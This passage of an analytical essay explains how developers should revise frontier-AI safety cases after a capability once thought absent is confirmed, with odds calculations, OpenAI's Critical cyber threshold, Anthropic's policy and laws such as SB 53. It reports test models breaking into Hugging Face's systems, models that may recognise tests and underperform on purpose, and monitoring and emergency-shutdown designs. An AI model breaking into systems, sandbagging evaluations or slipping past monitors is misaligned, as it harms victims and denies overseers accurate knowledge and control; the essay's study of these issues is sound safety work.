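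A developer should be less willing to rely on a model's inability when safeguards become less burdensome. If new filters halve the harm of wrongly rejecting the claim of inability in the running example, wrongly accepting it becomes 20 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. The maximum acceptable odds that the model has the capability then fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the hundred failures no longer justify accepting the claim. Anthropic's decision makes sense on this reasoning even if the model was probably below the threshold.

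A precaution like this can also leave the original question unanswered for a long time. Sixteen months later, Anthropic still could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 met its threshold for known weapons. This uncertainty is tolerable while the protections work, but outsiders learn less about what the models can do, and the developer has no higher level of protection to move to unless it has already built one.

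### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model at the High level. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
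- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

(A hardened target is one with strong defences.)

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and ruled out Critical based on a null result. OpenAI gave the model large computing budgets to search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Some runs lasted several days. The model found promising flaws and built parts of exploits, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI applied the same conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they did worse on other cyber tests.

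This test was better than many because the budget was large and the model had to prove each success. But it mainly measured the first condition, building exploits for particular pieces of software. It was weaker evidence about the second, which also covers choosing a strategy and carrying out a whole attack. In its launch announcement, OpenAI limited the finding to "the conditions tested" and acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

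Outside testing had produced some successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports low success rates on its hardest challenges, but each success meant that the model had compromised a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions. Irregular did not think the model had reached a new threshold, because GPT-5.5 had found the most severe flaws too. GPT-5.5's results show that the capability wasn't new, but they don't show that it was below Critical, since GPT-5.5 could also have been rated too low.

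On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies confirmed the event, so the dispute was about whether it met the definition of Critical.

Nolan (2026) collected outside experts' views in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria for Critical. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the words "of all severity levels" might require a more severe kind of exploit than the models had used. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the event fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did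 not answer Nolan's questions about the classification, but said it would publish a technical report after its review.

The experts have a stronger case on the second condition than on the first, because one break-in could show that a model can plan and carry out a complete attack, but not that it can exploit "many" critical systems. Even the second condition is in doubt, because OpenAI had not defined "hardened". Several models also took part, so the success might have depended on the prototype rather than on Sol.

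Under Popper's rule, the event refutes any claim that these models together could not attack a real company. For it to also refute the claim that Sol was below Critical, Sol must have been able to carry out the attack alone, and Hugging Face must count as a hardened target. Under the odds rule, the earlier null result carries little weight against the event because that test mostly examined a different condition. Under the suspension rule, OpenAI should have stopped relying on Sol's rating until it explained which part of the definition the event failed to meet. This was the right response because the uncertainty came partly from OpenAI's own wording and OpenAI had the records to resolve it.

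OpenAI later said that its production safeguards would probably have prevented the break-in. Even if that is true, it is an argument about controls, so it can't explain why the models were below Critical.

OpenAI followed the suspension rule much more closely with its next model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It reached this conclusion after only a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring, while continuing to test what the model could do. OpenAI repeated in the same statement that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High, but gave no new argument for that rating.

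By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and used far fewer tokens. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into complete working exploits.

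These results also bear on Sol's earlier rating, because they show that OpenAI's methods could bring out the capability in the first Critical condition in at least one model. Sol's weaker results are therefore better evidence that it did not meet that condition. The new results add little evidence about the second condition, the one the break-in had put in doubt.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating when the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI called it the first model to reach Critical, which implies that the company had not given that rating to either model named in the Hugging Face disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

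For Astra, the suspension lasted 25 days and ended with a finding that the capability was real. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before acting, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under weaker protections. The delay also had a downside, because OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the break-in and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

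After OpenAI gave up the inability claim, it had to argue that Astra's safeguards and behaviour made it safe to release, and part of that argument was another null result. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible cyber tasks and planted targets nearby that they could attack to cheat. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Sol serves as a positive control, since a model that behaved like Sol would have less than a 5% chance of making no attempt in just four independent tests. But that calculation assumes that Astra didn't behave better because it recognised the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

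## How to revise the safety case after a confirmed success

In the running example, the report of success has now passed every check, and the chance that the model has the capability stands at 97%. The developer can no longer rely on the claim that the model lacks it. But that claim was one part of a longer argument, and the method that produced the null results probably supported other claims too. The developer should take five steps, in this order:

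1. Withdraw the claim or narrow it.
2. Mark every other claim that depended on it.
3. Find out why the earlier tests missed the capability.
4. Repeat those tests with the method that succeeded, on this model and on related ones.
5. Decide what other argument will now show that the system is safe.

Withdrawing the claim comes first because the other steps can take weeks, and people may be relying on it in the meantime. The claim should stay in the record, marked as false. If it was a claim about probability, it should instead be marked as withdrawn under the rule set in advance.

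### Claims that depended on the old one

In the cyber template, the damage travels upwards, since a success on the exploitation challenges leaves every claim above them unsupported.

A confirmed success also weakens the safety case for other risk models. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest risk models. Once the AI succeeds at one of those, they no longer have a reason to skip the harder ones, and the developer may have no test results for them.

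A confirmed success in one model may also affect safety arguments for others. OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in its Terra and Luna models partly because they did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it judged gpt-oss by comparing it with o3. If OpenAI had underestimated Sol or o3, its conclusions about the weaker models would need new support.

When a safety claim proves false, the hardest effects to find are the safeguards that the developer left out because it thought the model was harmless. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist's account in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Searching the safety case for claims that cite the false one won't reveal a missing monitor, so the developer also has to ask what it would have done differently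 if it had known about the capability from the start.

### Why the tests missed it

In the running example, bad luck almost certainly doesn't explain the hundred failures. If the old method could bring out the capability, each trial would have had a 10% chance of success, and the chance of a hundred failures in a row would have been about 1 in 38,000. After only ten failures, there would still have been a 45% chance that the method worked and the developer had been unlucky.

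To find the cause, the developer can rerun the old test with only the new budget, then only the new tools, then only the new prompts. Since two changes may have to be combined to work, it should also start from the successful set-up and remove one thing at a time. The transcripts may show that the model refused some steps, or that it recognised the test and underperformed.

The cause of the earlier failures determines which other test results are in doubt. If the model lacked a debugger, only tests in which a debugger would help are affected. If the token limit was too low, every test with the same limit is affected. If the model underperformed on purpose, the developer can't trust any of its null results, including those in biology.

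### Why other null results lose value

Suppose the developer also used the old method to test for a second capability, moving from one hacked computer to others on the same network. The developer started with the same 20% estimate and the same 30% chance that the method would miss the capability, then lowered the estimate to 7% after a hundred failures.

Nobody has reported that the model can spread through a network. But the developer now knows that its method missed something else the model could do, and suppose this raises the chance that the method is inadequate here from 30% to 80%. A capable model would then fail all hundred trials with a probability of about 0.8, so the chance of capability becomes

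$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8} \approx 17\%.$$

The odds are now 0.2, twice the developer's limit of 0.1 for accepting an inability claim. The developer therefore has to stop relying on the network claim as well. The hundred failures have not changed, but they are now easier to explain without supposing that the model lacks the capability.

The size of the change depends on how strongly misses go together. Let $m$ be the original chance of a miss, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between missing one capability and missing the other. After one known miss, the chance of another is

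$$m' = m + \rho(1-m).$$

| Correlation between misses | Chance that the method misses the network capability | Chance that the model has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 7% |
| 0.14 | 40% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 14% |
| 0.71 | 80% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

The 80% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, but a correlation of 0.14 is enough to bring the odds to the limit. Most developers would find it hard to argue for a correlation below 0.14 when the same staff ran both tests with the same tools and budget. The best argument for a low correlation is a specific diagnosis of why the old method failed. If it failed only because it lacked software for one kind of industrial controller, its results on ordinary office networks may be nearly as reliable as before.

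Discrediting the method can't raise the estimate above the original 20%, because a useless test is no evidence either way. The success itself might raise it above 20% if the two skills usually go together. For example, the developer might raise its starting estimate for the network capability from 20% to 30%, which would make the final estimate about 26%.

### Repeating the tests

The developer can now try the new method on the network capability. In the running example, the new method yields a reported success half the time if the model is capable and 2% of the time if it isn't. A campaign with no reported success therefore multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.5/0.98, or 0.51, which lowers them from 0.2 to 0.102, still just above the limit. A second independent campaign with the same result would lower them to 0.052, a chance of about 5%. The second campaign will add little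 if both have the same blind spot, so it makes sense to give it to a different team.

The model is now also a positive control for the capability that the old tests missed. Any method the developer wants to rely on in future should be able to reproduce the known success. This is only a minimum requirement, because at the usual 95% confidence, a method that succeeds on its one control could still work on as few as 5% of capable models.

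Among related models, the developer should review those already released first, because people can use them now. Smaller models from the same family, fine-tuned versions, and models still in training come next. If the old test method was inadequate for a released model, failed tests that used it are weak evidence about that model, however long ago the developer recorded them.

### What replaces the inability argument

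A developer that gives up an inability claim has to argue that safeguards contain the capability or that the model reliably behaves well. OpenAI argued both for Astra. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers have to handle the remaining 8.5%, so OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring and limited access to the most advanced cyber features.

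Such an argument takes more resources to maintain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new internal monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the work. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on every model at Sol's level or above, not only on Astra.

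The safeguards that replace an inability claim can also fail unnoticed. The Next Web reports that after Anthropic introduced weapons filters with Claude Opus 4, it ran 133 million contractor chats without them over eleven months ending in April 2026. Those chats lacked the safeguard meant to make up for the uncertain inability claim. A revised safety case therefore needs evidence that its safeguards are switched on everywhere the old claim applied.

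### Protocols for revision and emergencies

All five steps are easier if the developer has agreed on them before the success. The cyber template calls for two protocols. The revision protocol, a policy document attached to the safety case, sets out how to update the case when circumstances change. The emergency protocol covers how to take the system offline promptly if there is evidence that the case is failing.

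Goemans and colleagues list two reasons why an emergency protocol may not work. Harm could come faster than the developer can notice and respond, and commercial incentives weigh heavily against shutting down a product. They leave both problems for a full safety case to solve. The commercial incentives are a good reason to set the triggers in advance and to name someone outside the product team who can act on them. An emergency protocol is also little use for a model with downloadable weights, since the developer cannot take other people's copies offline. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety case for such a model needs more foresight at the start.

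In the template, both protocols support the claim about novel attacks, for which no tests exist. The claim about conventional attacks needs that support just as much, because the tests for those attacks may have missed something, so it would be better to attach the protocols to the whole case.

Carmen Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose making revision continuous and partly automatic. They borrow safety performance indicators from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a limit that shows when the claim no longer holds. Software can then check the argument against the latest information about the system and flag the parts that need attention. They demonstrate the idea on the same cyber template.

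For the network claim, one indicator might be the model's score on a small set of tasks that the developer repeats every week with the best public tools. This would detect a gradual rise in capability as tools improve. It would miss a capability that the tasks fail to bring out, which is what went wrong in the running example, so the system also needs a way for outsiders' reports to trigger the alarm.

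### What current rules require

Few rules specify what a developer must do when it learns that a model is more capable than it had thought. The table compares the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, two state laws, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Rule | Does finding a capability, without any harm, trigger a duty? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
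| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Within a reasonable time |
| California's SB 53 | No duty to report an incident | 15 days for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | No duty to report an incident | 72 hours for incidents |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes for some new or internal models; otherwise at the next scheduled report | 30 days for internal models; reports every 3–6 months |
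| OpenAI's framework | Yes, if the capability reaches a threshold | Before release for High; during development for Critical |

The EU code comes closest to the steps above. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If the signatory has reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds, it must update the report and record what changed. The code's examples include new capabilities and developments that show the original assessment was materially wrong. A confirmed success that contradicts an important inability claim would usually qualify. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The duty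 to update does not depend on harm, unlike the code's separate duty to report serious incidents.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of the definition covers death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to cause harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An exploit that works on a laboratory copy of a controller is therefore not an incident under the law.

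Other parts of SB 53 still matter to a developer whose claim has been refuted. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would find it hard to use that defence if it kept publishing an inability claim after confirming a success. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must follow their own published safety frameworks, so a promise to revise the safety case can become enforceable if it appears in the framework.

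So it matters which document contains the promise. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and said that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline does not help with a capability that has caused no incident.

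### Anthropic's policy since version 3

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, much depended on whether the company could rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so that its case did not depend on the capability judgment alone. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

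Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that consider capabilities, threats and safeguards together. The thresholds remain, but Anthropic does not promise to meet the full protections it recommends for each one regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) now depends much less on models lacking dangerous capabilities. Its section on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings makes eight claims, only one of which is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Others concern how likely the models are to have harmful aims and how well safeguards would limit the damage. The report lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among its limitations.

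A single success can therefore change an estimate of risk without reversing a yes-or-no decision. In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Revising an estimate by degrees is closer to how evidence works, but it leaves outsiders less able to tell what the company would have to do after a given success. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the added transparency valuable but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting.

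The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to publish an extra analysis when testers find a new weapons capability in a model already on the market. It requires one when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic could therefore wait for the next Risk Report to address the new weapons capability, possibly for months, though it could act sooner.

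Anthropic can cross a threshold without any model having demonstrated the capability. The threshold for automated research counts as met if Anthropic observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress, or expects it to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible, but a safety case that mentions the threshold now needs to specify whether the threshold is being applied to the model or the company.

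### OpenAI's rewrite

When OpenAI published the current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that until then its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release. The framework's duties depend on capability, and a footnote says developers may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI responded to Astra by pausing only part of the work. Strictly, the requirement applies only once a model reaches the threshold, and OpenAI was not yet sure that Astra had. But a rule that applies only after a firm finding gives a developer a reason to delay that finding, so the rewritten framework should specify what happens while the answer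 is uncertain.

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August. It said it needed a broader approach that would combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. On 1 September it was still judging Astra by its 2025 thresholds. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the new framework would require it to recheck older ratings when a testing method proves inadequate, as the case of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests it should.

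### A specimen entry

An entry in the revised safety case for the running example might read as follows. The claim numbers, dates and cause of the miss are invented.

> This is version 2 of claim 12, dated 9 March 2027. Version 1 said that an amateur had less than a 10% chance of producing a working exploit for any listed industrial control product. We withdraw it, without a narrower replacement, because a confirmed success on 16 February met all its conditions and our rule was to withdraw after one. Claims 9 (amateurs and infrastructure), 4 (conventional attacks) and 1 (overall cyber risk) have lost their support. Claims 10 and 11, on harder attacks, relied on claim 12 and have no tests of their own. We missed the capability because the old method stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens, so we no longer rely on any null result with that limit, for this model or the two smaller ones. Nobody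 has reported a success against claim 13 (spreading through a network), but our estimate of the chance of capability rose from 7% to 17%. One campaign with the new method found nothing and lowered it to 9.3%, which is still above our limit of 9.1%, so the claim stays suspended. A second team will report by 30 March. We now rely on filters on exploit requests, monitoring of all use with tools, and restricted access. On 8 March we confirmed that the filters were running on every route to the model, including staff and contractor accounts. If they fail, the security lead can take the model offline without further approval. The next review is on 30 March, or immediately if anyone reports a success against claim 13.
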